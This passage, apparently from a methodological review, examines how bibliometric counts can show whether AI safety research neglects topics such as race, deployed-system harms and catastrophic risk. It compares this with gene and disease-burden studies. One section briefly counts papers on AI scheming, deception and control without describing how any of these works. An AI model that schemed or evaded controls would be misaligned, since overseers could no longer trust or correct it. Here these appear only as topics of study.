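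The remaining expectation was that researchers would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem, even when a safety measure had caused it. Only three of 254 race-focused papers described the harm as a safety problem. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, or the training that teaches chatbots to behave well, disadvantaged speakers of African American English, but presented this as a question of ethics.

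Silva and Oduro checked the labels by giving samples of the papers, with the same instructions, to Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities, but only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was a main goal, the decision that produced the final total of 2,182. Most papers got the same label for that decision, which lowers kappa. A measure less sensitive to this imbalance gives 0.79.

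One author then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's model on 96 (73%), including 30 of the 35 about race. All four errors about naming Black communities were omissions, so the figure of 77 is a minimum. Nobody checked the labels on which the two models agreed. Both models used the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't test those definitions.

### How much of the result comes from the definition

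Under the rules, most work on social bias in language models counted as ethics. A paper on bias counted as safety only if it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models, for example by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures). Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the rarity of race in the safety papers is therefore "partly true by construction". They chose this definition of safety because companies use a similar one in their safety frameworks, and they wanted to know what it covers. They also offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class label.

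The most obvious count is how often safety papers mention race at all, but it also depends on the rules that decide which papers are safety papers. *Rethinking AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Becerra Sandoval and Jing, draws lessons from the history of community work on road safety. It names Black communities and frames its argument in terms of safety, but the study classified it as an ethics paper. If the study had classified it as a safety paper, the number of safety papers naming Black communities would be one instead of zero. That difference is small, but the zero is the most quotable figure in the study, and it depends on classification decisions like this one.

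Vocabulary is a better measure in principle, since an author whose paper is classed as ethics can still describe a harm as a safety failure. However, the second-stage instructions included each paper's class before the question about its vocabulary. Seeing the label "ethics" may make a model more likely to interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "harmful output" as ethical language. Gemma 4 received the same label, so its agreement doesn't rule out this bias. Running the 254 papers again without the label would take little compute and would largely resolve whether the label affected the results.

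Place of publication is the most convincing of the three measures because it is a matter of record. The four machine learning conferences published almost 53,000 papers, of which 30 focus on race. But the conclusion that race research and safety research appear in different places depends on knowing which papers are about safety. It also fits the language conferences less well, since they publish safety research too, and 85 of their 14,605 papers focus on race, about ten times the rate at the machine learning conferences. The models also coded race only in papers classed as safety or ethics, so they would have missed a paper classed as reliability about, say, a medical scanner that makes more errors on darker skin.

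A rough calculation shows how much the definition could matter. If every ethics paper at the machine learning and language conferences that focuses on race or names Black communities counted as safety instead, the safety class would have about 2,300 papers. About 5% of them would focus on race and 1.5% (34 papers) would name Black communities, close to the 6% and 1.8% among ethics papers. This reclassification goes much too far, since many of those papers have little to do with the most advanced systems, and any sensible broader definition would bring in other papers as well. But it suggests that the sharp contrast between safety and ethics depends heavily on how safety is defined. Papers naming Black communities are rare under any definition, because they make up only 1.2% of the two classes combined.

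### The missing papers on catastrophic risk

The same study contains what amounts to a positive control, although Silva and Oduro do not present it as one. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal with four of the field's best-known concerns:

- scheming and deception by AI systems (14 papers)
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11)
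- control, meaning safeguards that should work even if an AI tries to get around them (2)
- biological risk (1)

Silva and Oduro find this surprising because the field publicly justifies its work by citing catastrophic risk. Safety researchers may neglect the dangers they talk about most, or they may publish on them in places the study didn't search.

There are good reasons to suspect that the main-track conference papers Silva and Oduro searched don't fully represent AI safety research. To define safety and its subtopics, they relied on documents such as companies' safety frameworks, a technical report from Anthropic's alignment team and a preprint on international research priorities. As evidence that the field focuses on dangerous capabilities, they cite a preprint in which Google DeepMind researchers tested their own models. None of these sources is a main-track conference paper, so all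 of them fall outside the corpus.

Some of the missing work may also be in the corpus under another topic. The table gives each paper one primary topic, so a paper that attacks a model to see whether it will help make a pathogen might be listed under red-teaming. The count also leaves out the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are a natural place to publish tests of dangerous capabilities.

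For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of the results were relevant. They found that work on explaining AI decisions drove most of the field's growth. They found far fewer papers on reward hacking, in which a system games its objective, or on interruptibility, which is whether people can safely stop a system. They suggested that this might be because some organisations chose not to publish, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation that kept most of its work private for security reasons. They also noted that a good deal of other research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and the comments below them.

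The informal literature on AI safety is large enough to change a count. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and 707 papers from a preprint server. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in the papers. The three-to-one ratio of posts to papers may overstate the forum's share of the research, because a post may be only a few paragraphs long or summarise an existing paper.

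The split between theory and applied work matters more for a claim of neglect. Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The share fell partly because research on language models grew so fast. But theorists who mostly post on a forum would rarely appear in the count in any year, so the low total of 37 papers is weak evidence that the field has ignored theory.

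Company research is also easy to miss. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no papers from Anthropic when they searched OpenAlex, and had to collect them from the company's website. Their data also lacked the final version of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and is one of the most influential in alignment. They had only an earlier version, without those citations. Even after adding company websites, they left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which describe many of their tests for dangerous capabilities.

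So the 28 papers are probably a severe undercount of work on these risks. The size of the undercount is unknown because nobody has run the same classification on forum posts, preprints and company reports. If doing so turned up hundreds of documents on scheming and AI control, the conference count would have failed its positive control for those topics.

That wouldn't necessarily make it equally bad at finding work on race, because most people who study race and AI are academics who publish at conferences, including the three ethics conferences in the corpus. But Silva and Oduro ask what safety researchers have written about race, and those researchers may publish that work in the same places as their other work. For example, the count would miss a test for racial bias in a company's system card. Their finding therefore holds for main-track conference papers but is much less certain for the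 field as a whole.

### What co-authorship shows

Researchers can also use counts to study who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. About 45% of the papers fell into each group, and the other 9.5% were mixed.

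They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one community and interpret this as strong evidence of a divide.

The overall average of 83.1% seems to leave out half the authors. Of the 4,564, 1,233 had written purely on safety and 1,003 purely on ethics, while the other 2,328 (51%) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. An overall average would normally lie between those two figures, but 83.1% is higher than both.

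The numbers are consistent if links to mixed authors are excluded. For every link between a safety author and an ethics author, 73.5% implies about 2.8 links between safety authors, and 68.2% implies about 2.1 between ethics authors. So 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, are within a community. The same arithmetic reproduces the study's figures for a second network, which links papers instead of people. The 83.1% therefore almost certainly describes specialists only. They are separated, since random pairing would put only about half of their links within a community. But the figure does not cover the half of regular authors who had published in both areas.

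Other results in the study are less striking beside their comparison figures. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics groups, only slightly more than the 86.4% that Roytburg and Miller found after shuffling the labels at random. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. That gap is real, but pairs of ethics authors are slightly less likely still to reach each other in five steps, at 15.0%.

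The labels are also rough. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers in a test set and 80% of the ethics papers. The test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the search probably finds a smaller share of the wider literature. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions, and Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers. But the checkers agreed on 111 of the 120, which is 92.5%, so the reported figure appears to be plain agreement, without kappa's correction for chance.

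The main difficulty in using co-authorship to show that a field overlooked something is that it measures collaboration, not knowledge. People can read each other's work for years without writing a paper together. The two communities' criticisms of each other even suggest that they know a fair amount about each other. Critics on the ethics side argue that work on existential risk distracts from harms already happening, and some engineers reply that the ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller similarly describe their results as a measure of social and institutional separation, which need not mean that ideas fail to pass between the communities.

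The mixed authors have published in both vocabularies, but they aren't necessarily better evidence of awareness, because the vocabularies overlap. "Human feedback" is on the safety list and "human-in-the-loop" is on the ethics list, so someone could become a mixed author without taking any interest in the other community. A co-authorship network can show where an idea would have had trouble spreading, but finding out whether it spread anyway takes citations, letters or interviews.

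A different selection of papers makes the field look much more united. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post from 2026, social science PhD students examined 200 papers they had hand-picked to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. This doesn't contradict the finding of a divide, because one shared co-author is enough to connect two large groups, and the papers averaged at least nine authors each. The selection is a bigger limitation for finding overlooked topics. A commenter pointed out that one training programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers, many of them probably not in the sample. An overlooked topic is also, by definition, unlikely to have made it into the canon.

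### What happens when the definition changes

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on the 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, Silva and Oduro gave 81% the same label. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, Silva and Oduro agreed on only 27%, and put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety included robustness, explainability and software verification, so the two teams described quite different fields from many of the same papers.

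Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a broad definition of AI safety because they think people have come to identify it too closely with existential risk, and they wanted to see what peer-reviewed safety research covers. In November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added papers by following references to and from 11 influential works. After reading the resulting 2,783 candidates, they kept the 383 that focused on AI, had a clear safety motive and offered something of general use.

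Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails when its data are corrupted or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes existential risk and whether an AI would let people correct it. From this, they conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

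That fairly describes the papers they found, but the search terms affected which papers those were. A search for words beginning "robust" will return many papers on robustness to noise. A paper on racial bias would turn up only if it also used one of the three word stems. The requirement of general use would have excluded many studies of a single application, such as a credit score or a hospital tool, and researchers often find harms in use through such studies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also point out that they left out the forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

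Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found few papers on catastrophic risk and took this as a sign of a healthy breadth of practical work. Silva and Oduro also found few, but concluded that the field doesn't even study its own declared priorities. Both pairs treat the published record as a reasonable guide to what the field works on, which is doubtful for catastrophic risk.

Strauss and colleagues defined safety to include the period after a system's release. They studied generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research. Because AI papers often have dozens of authors, the researchers credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. They then searched by keyword for areas they considered risky, including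 medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of these areas.

These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, so a company that published a lot on making models faster would have a lower percentage even if it did just as much work on medical risk. The keywords are also narrow. Those for medicine cover only hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses would not count. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers on behaviour covers addiction, one of the two risks that Chalkidis and Søgaard call overlooked, but their keyword list for behaviour includes "addictive" and not "addiction", "companion" or "dependence". The true numbers are probably higher, although only a very poor search would find no papers on a well-studied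 topic.

| Study | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems | 2,182 safety papers, 8 of which mention race |
| Roytburg and Miller | Proceedings of 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | The above, plus robustness and explainability | 2,874 pure safety papers; 83% of specialists' collaborations stay within one community |
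| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science and Scopus up to November 2023, plus some preprints | Any general contribution with a clear safety motive | 383 papers, most often on noise and outliers |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Technical and policy work before and after release | 1,178 safety papers; 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers cover high-risk areas |
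| *Researching Alignment Research* | Forum posts and preprints up to 2022 | Research on AI alignment | 2,138 posts and 707 papers, with theory mostly in the posts |
| ETO | Articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | A very broad range, including bias and explainability | About 45,000 articles, roughly 2% of AI research |

Despite these differences, all three counts show that safety researchers publish little about systems in actual use. Silva and Oduro found deployed systems in 0.8% of safety papers, but their definition favored experiments on models. Strauss and colleagues included research on systems after release and still found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies apply to their products every day. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh noticed a shortage of real-world tests of robots and other physical systems. Since the scarcity appears under three definitions,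 a narrow definition can't fully explain it.

The apparent gap in research on harms from the use of AI systems may reflect a lack of publications more than a lack of work. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems, and Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep what they learn from those records private. If so, people inside the companies could know a good deal about harms that published research appears to have missed.

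### Where the authors work

ETO has the broadest figures on where AI safety research comes from. Its earlier summary, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. American authors contributed to 40% of them, European authors to 19% and Chinese authors to 12%. In ETO's newest figures, which cover 2018 through 2023, the American share is 30%, the European 18% and the Chinese 12%.

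The apparent rapid shrinking of the American lead is probably due to a change between the two updates, either in the underlying records or in the way ETO's software classified them. The two periods have five of their six years in common, and ETO's reported growth rate implies that 2017 contributed only about 2,000 articles. If the records for 2018 to 2022 had stayed the same, 2023 would have had to add about 17,000 articles, only one in seven of them with an American author. That would mean a fall from 40% to 14% in a single year, which is hard to believe.

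Missing affiliations could account for much of the shift. At least 29% of the articles in the earlier figures had no recorded author from the United States, China or Europe, compared with at least 40% in the newer ones. Some of those articles come from other parts of the world, but ETO warns that some have no information about their authors' countries. If American affiliations had dropped out of the database, the American share would fall and the remainder would grow, much as they did.

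The figures still support the claim that a few places dominate the field, especially its most cited work. ETO found that 44% of the top 10% most cited articles in each year had American authors, compared with 30% of all articles. China's share is harder to judge because the count excludes articles that exist only in Chinese.

These shares measure where authors work, not what they write about. To test whether the field's geographic concentration has led it to overlook risks elsewhere, a researcher would have to count papers by both topic and country, and include those in languages other than English.

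## Comparing research attention with a measure of importance

A count might show that 0.7% of a field's papers deal with a topic, but it can't show whether that is too little. The topic may be trivial, already solved, or impossible to study with current methods. To call it neglected, a critic needs an estimate of how much attention to expect that doesn't come from the field's own habits. Researchers have based such estimates on a complete list of the things a field could study, a measure of need, or the number of papers that chance alone would produce.

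### A complete list: human genes

Biologists have a nearly complete list of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, so they can count the ones that hardly anyone has studied. Few other fields can do this. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined data on these genes from 36 sources. They found that 5% of the genes accounted for half of the publications. Genes that biologists had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Another 27% of genes had never had a full publication. Because the team included only genes with at least one paper, these had presumably come up only in studies that covered many genes at once.

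To find out why, the team trained a model on 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes to predict how many papers each gene has. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect, and a model with only 15 of the features did almost as well. The 15 include the gene's length, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Scientists had suspected that all of them affected how easily researchers could study a gene with older laboratory methods. Today's literature therefore partly reflects what those methods could detect.

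The most studied genes do matter more on average, and were three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in a genome-wide study (one that tests genes across the whole genome). But funding didn't follow medical importance very closely. A model based on genes' features, and on when biologists first described their animal counterparts, predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Known links between genes and diseases, used alone, predicted it with a correlation of only 0.43. This comparison is a little unfair to the funders, because biologists can record a link to a disease only after somebody has looked for one.

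Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, the gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, but nobody had followed up on it until shortly before the study appeared. Lack of data no longer explains most of the gaps, because information that could guide an experiment already exists for 83% of the genes without a full publication.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which researchers drop understudied genes. Experiments might never flag them, authors might leave them out when writing up, or later researchers might not pursue them. The experiments in 148 studies of gene activity flagged 18,295 genes in total, but the titles and abstracts named only 161. A large drop was to be expected, because 18,295 is nearly every protein-coding gene and an abstract has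 room for only a few. However, the 161 were much better studied than genes in general, while the flagged genes as a whole were about average. Later papers that cited these studies named 692 of the flagged genes, which were about as well studied as the 161. Most of the loss therefore happened between the experiment and the write-up.

The team then tested 45 explanations that other scientists had proposed and found that 33 were associated with which genes authors named. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a standard catalogue offered a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene) for that gene. The most informative numerical factor was how many papers on the gene already existed. Since 2001, papers on obscure genes have typically received more citations than papers on better-known genes, although researchers may worry that they attract few. For genome-wide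 studies, the difference was too small to detect.

Biologists could have started afresh with Covid-19 because it was a new disease. But according to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, they still passed over genes flagged in genome-wide data if those genes had been little studied before the pandemic. At the time of the study, it was too early to know how important any of these genes were.

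Any complete list can show which items nobody has studied, but not how much study each one deserves. Biologists, for example, don't think every gene should get an equal share of the papers.

### Need: the burden of disease

Health researchers can roughly estimate how much research attention each topic deserves because the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes figures for the burden of each disease. The WHO measures this burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

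Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, compared the burden of 111 conditions in 2002 and 2004, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), with the number of papers on each condition a year later, about 3.8 million papers in all. Worldwide, conditions with a heavier burden did not get more papers. Each extra 10 million DALYs was associated with an estimated 5.1% fewer papers, with a confidence interval from 10.7% fewer to 1.0% more. They also estimated the market for treating each condition by multiplying the DALYs lost in each country by income per person, which gives more weight to sick people in rich countries. Each extra $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6% more papers.

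By contrast, an extra 10 million DALYs in a country went with about 74% more papers by that country's researchers, although the interval was wide (17% to 131%). Researchers seem to respond to illness in their own countries, and most of them work in rich ones. The global mismatch could therefore arise without anyone deciding to neglect the diseases of the poor.

Dividing a topic's share of papers by its share of need gives a simple measure of the mismatch. Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, did this for 134 diseases, using papers from 2010 to 2014 and the disease burden in 2010, measured in years of healthy life lost. Diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, had 34% of the papers and 13% of the burden, a ratio of 2.6. Diseases found almost only in poorer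 countries, such as malaria, had 4% of the papers and 14% of the burden, a ratio of 0.29. The first group had roughly ten times as many papers per year of healthy life lost.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues themselves say that nobody should expect a one-to-one ratio of research to burden. Many women die in childbirth from complications that doctors already know how to treat, and more biomedical research will not bring them the treatment. Scientists also have to pick problems they can make progress on. *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* lists three things that determine how much research a health problem needs: its burden, the need for new knowledge or products, and the work already under way. Statisticians have measured burden in detail, but experts have assessed the need for new knowledge or products only for some diseases and at irregular intervals.

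*Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* covers five eye conditions. Cataract and refractive disorders, such as short sight, account for 90% of the burden but 53% of the papers, while glaucoma accounts for 5% of the burden and 31% of the papers. Much of this mismatch is probably sensible, because glasses correct most refractive errors and a routine operation replaces a clouded lens, whereas no treatment restores the sight that glaucoma destroys. But some of the mismatch may not be sensible, since research on delivering glasses and surgery cheaply could also do a lot of good.

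A shrinking mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts*, compared 8.6 million papers with disease burden from 1999 to 2021 and found that the mismatch halved between 1999 and 2019. It fell almost exactly as much when they recalculated it with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 level, but didn't fall when they held disease burden at its 1999 level instead. The mismatch had shrunk because the burden of infectious disease declined, while researchers hardly changed what they studied. Researchers can change topics quickly, though. Because of Covid-19, the share of disease research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% in 2019 to at least 12% in both 2020 and 2021.

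Schmallenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rests on a value judgement, that research should follow disease burden. As a result, successful research can look excessive. If a vaccine nearly eliminates a disease, the burden drops and the papers still being published seem out of proportion, even if that research is keeping the disease under control.

### Chance: pairs of topics that rarely meet

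The remaining yardstick suits claims about combinations, such as "researchers study medical AI and they study deskilling, but they ignore deskilling in medicine". It requires no list and no measure of need. If two topics were independent, meaning that a paper on one was neither more nor less likely than any other paper to deal with the other, the expected number of papers on both would be:

expected papers on both = (papers on A × papers on B) / all papers

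Suppose a corpus has 100,000 papers on AI, of which 6,000 are about medicine and 500 are about deskilling. Medicine makes up 6% of the corpus, so if the two topics were unrelated, we would expect 6% of the deskilling papers to be about medicine too, which is 30 papers (6,000 × 500 / 100,000).

If 30 papers are expected and a search finds only 3, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the probability of finding 3 or fewer is less than one in a billion. But this shows only that the topics are not independent, which is true of most pairs of topics. The search may miss medical papers because they describe deskilling in other words, or the people who study deskilling may be mostly interested in office work.

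The expected number also depends on the corpus. If the analyst searched a million computing papers instead, and the extra 900,000 dealt with neither topic, the expected number would be 6,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 3. The same three papers would match the number expected by chance. The calculation is therefore meaningful only within a field where papers on both topics could reasonably appear.

Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017), in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, applied this method to 20 biomedical fields, from alcoholism to working memory. They examined pairs of National Library of Medicine subject headings that each appeared on at least 1% of a field's papers. They called a pair a gap if at least 10 papers with both headings would be expected by chance but none had been published by the end of 2005. They found 5,221 gaps. Over the next five years, researchers published on about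 a quarter of them overall (31% in the average field), and these papers were cited somewhat more than other papers in the same fields.

Peng and colleagues describe four kinds of gap. To tell them apart, they checked how often each pair of subjects appeared together elsewhere in medicine, whether the same people wrote about both in separate papers, and how much meaningful vocabulary the titles of papers on one subject shared with those on the other.

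| Kind of gap | Typical signs | Example | Filled within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of indexing rules | The headings mean nearly the same thing | "Fatal Outcome" (one patient) and "Mortality" (a population) | Only three clear cases |
| No meaningful connection | Rare together everywhere, few shared authors, little shared vocabulary | Assisted suicide and the enzyme thymidine kinase | 9% of 862 |
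| Ready to be studied | Common together elsewhere, with many shared authors | Unstable angina and heart rupture after a heart attack | 48% of 185 |
| Groups that don't communicate | Rare together, few shared authors, much shared vocabulary | Liver cancer and neurons, in research on cell death | 22% of 45 |

Gaps attributed to groups that don't communicate come closest to what people mean by an overlooked topic. Only 45 gaps met the criteria for this kind, compared with 862 that probably had no scientific point. These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because roughly four-fifths of the gaps fitted none of the definitions. The evidence that the 45 were neglected is fairly weak. Researchers filled them almost as often as other gaps (22% against 25%), and Peng and colleagues inferred the lack of communication from publication patterns without asking any researchers.

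The 1% rule is the biggest drawback for claims about neglect, because it restricts the method to missing combinations of well-studied topics. Deskilling, with 500 papers out of 100,000, would be too rare to qualify. Some such threshold is necessary, though, because chance predicts almost no overlap between two rare topics, so finding no papers on both would not be evidence of neglect.

### What could serve as a yardstick for AI risks

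AI risks have no equivalent of the list of genes, and no unit of burden like the DALY. Risk taxonomies, incident databases and expert surveys are the obvious substitutes, but each reflects what its compilers happened to notice. This is a serious problem when testing whether a topic was overlooked.

The largest taxonomy of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines existing lists (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers eight subdomains, so if coverage were even, each subdomain would appear in a third of the frameworks. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in 7% of them, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3%, or two frameworks.

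Slattery and colleagues treat these low figures as gaps for future frameworks to fill, not as evidence that the risks are minor. That is reasonable, but it means the repository measures attention. A critic who used it to measure importance would be comparing one record of what people write about with another. If the same community writes the papers and the frameworks, a topic it has missed will be absent from both, and the comparison will show no neglect.

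The repository includes only documents in English and leaves out frameworks about a single place or industry. A taxonomy of the risks of AI in Kenyan health care would not qualify, although Orembo's complaint about the global agenda concerns harms of this type. Experts suggested 40 of the 74 documents, so the result depends on which experts the team reached and what those experts had read. The repository also gives no likelihood or severity for any risk.

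The repository's growth does not show how complete it is either. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new frameworks added about 200 categories in December 2025. That is roughly 22 per framework, close to the overall average of 23. Many risks may still be unlisted, or the repository may be listing old risks again under new names, since it records each framework's own categories.

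The list is still useful for testing the claim that nobody knew of a risk. Its subdomains include emotional dependence on AI and people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" by handing decisions to it, which are close to the addiction and deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard call overlooked. So at least some people who write risk frameworks had thought of both, though they may or may not count as members of the field.

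Incident databases have the advantage of recording actual events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, also runs a tracker that sorts reported incidents by type of risk, cause and severity. The team's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that displays risks from the literature, incidents and governance documents side by side. The authors suggest using it to find risks with many papers and few incidents, or the reverse.

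Such a mismatch is worth investigating, but an incident reaches a database only if someone recognises the harm, connects it to an AI system and reports it. Deskilling is unlikely to be recorded because it has no specific date and often no identifiable victim. Harms found in confidential audits, such as the Eticas Foundation's, may also be missing. A database that relies on news reports in English will undercount harms outside English-speaking countries. Catastrophes that have not yet happened do not appear in incident data, but their absence does not show that research on preventing them is excessive. Even recorded harms are only roughly categorised, because each incident is assigned a single risk domain. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that many incidents involve several.

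Expert surveys can cover future harms and ask about severity, which the repository leaves out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey asks which risks will cause the most severe harm, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The result depends heavily on who answers. If most respondents work in the field under examination, they will tend to rank highly what they already study, and the survey will make the field's priorities look justified. Respondents also can't rank a risk that is missing from the questionnaire and that they haven't thought of themselves.

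The best available test probably uses several measures of importance from people who don't share sources or colleagues. A topic that ranks high in a survey of social workers, recurs in complaints to regulators and hardly appears in safety papers would be a much stronger candidate for neglect than one that is merely rare in a taxonomy. As with the scope definition, the critic should choose the measures before looking at the counts.

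### Oversight or deliberate choice

Even a perfect measure of importance would establish only that a topic got less attention than it deserved, not why. According to Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, researchers in rich countries wrote 58% of the world's papers on the diseases found almost only in poorer ones, so medical researchers in rich countries plainly knew about malaria. The shortage of research on such diseases reflects national priorities, markets and careers far more than ignorance.

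The gene studies are harder to interpret. The researchers whose work Richardson and colleagues examined had the neglected genes in their results and had deposited the data in public databases. Some may have looked only at the familiar names in a list of thousands. Others may have considered an obscure gene and dropped it because they had no plasmid, or discussed it in the body of the paper, which Richardson and colleagues didn't search. The abstract would be the same in each case. Richardson and colleagues say they cannot tell at which step between experiment and article a gene is left out.

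Knowing what neglected topics have in common doesn't show whether researchers overlooked them or decided against them. Genes that are hard to study get fewer papers, but that could be because biologists weighed the difficulty and chose something else, or because they never noticed those genes with the instruments they had. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about the people involved, such as a rejected grant proposal or the minutes of a meeting where they discussed the topic and turned it down.

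## Establishing who raised a topic first

A critic who says that outsiders raised a topic before the field did has to decide what counts as raising it. If the topic is a danger, raising it could mean mentioning it in passing, explaining how it would come about, producing evidence for it, or getting other people to act on it. A different person may do each of these, sometimes decades apart.

The 2008 financial crisis is a useful example because many people later claimed to have seen it coming. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, collected some of the warnings. In 2000 the economists Wynne Godley and Randall Wray argued that American growth depended on rising household debt and could not last. In 2002 Dean Baker, who runs a think tank in Washington, described how a fall in house prices would spread as builders stopped building and homeowners who felt poorer spent less. By 2006 Jens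 Sørensen, a graduate student in Copenhagen, had compared house prices in several countries over most of a century and concluded that they were in a bubble together. Which warning counts as first depends on whether the critic wants a mention, a mechanism or evidence. None of these people has much claim to having made others act. Bezemer wrote in a September 2009 newspaper article, *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, that the establishment had ignored them.

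The topic needs as precise a definition as the verb. *What does it mean to have "predicted the crisis"?* (2013), a blog post by the economist Noah Smith, separates three events: the fall in American house prices, the collapse of large parts of the financial industry, and the long recession. Someone could foresee one and miss the other two. A forecast can also be about an event's timing, size, duration or cause. Saying that something might happen is different from saying that it will.

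Whatever standard the critic chooses has to apply to both outsiders and members of the field. If an outsider gets credit for a remark in a newsletter while members of the field get credit only for a tested model, the outsider will nearly always come first.

### Dated records

A claim to priority needs a record with a date, and each type of record has its own weaknesses.

| Record | What the date shows | How it can mislead |
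|---|---|---|
| Submission date printed by a journal | The authors had sent in a manuscript | They may have added the idea later, perhaps at a reviewer's suggestion |
| Publication date | Anyone with access could read the paper from then on | It can trail the work by years, and online and print dates often differ |
| Preprint | The authors had posted some version | The current version may contain ideas that the first one lacked |
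| Conference talk | The speaker addressed an audience on a subject | The programme may give only a title, and speakers can edit their slides afterwards |
| Archived web page | The page had this content when the archive copied it | The content may be older than the first copy, and many pages were never copied |

A single document can have several dates. The cover of Bezemer's paper is dated 16 June 2009, but according to the repository's record, he deposited it on 24 June and the entry was last modified in September 2019. The eight days between the cover date and the deposit make no difference here, but they might if another group had posted the same list on 20 June.

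The gap between having an idea and publishing it can be much longer. In EconoSpeak's *Who Predicted The Crisis-Redux* (2013), the economist Barkley Rosser describes his own case. He had warned about housing on a blog whose owner later sealed the archive. He had forecast a crash in talks in March and December 2007. A model of how bubbles collapse, which he wrote with two colleagues, existed as a draft in 2005 but appeared in a journal only in 2011, because nobody wanted to publish it before the crash. What anyone could still read in 2013 was a blog post from July 2008, two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. By the public record Rosser was a few weeks early, and by his own account he was several years early. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but a reader could not check most of it. (Soon after he complained about the sealed archive, its owner announced that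 he would reopen it.)

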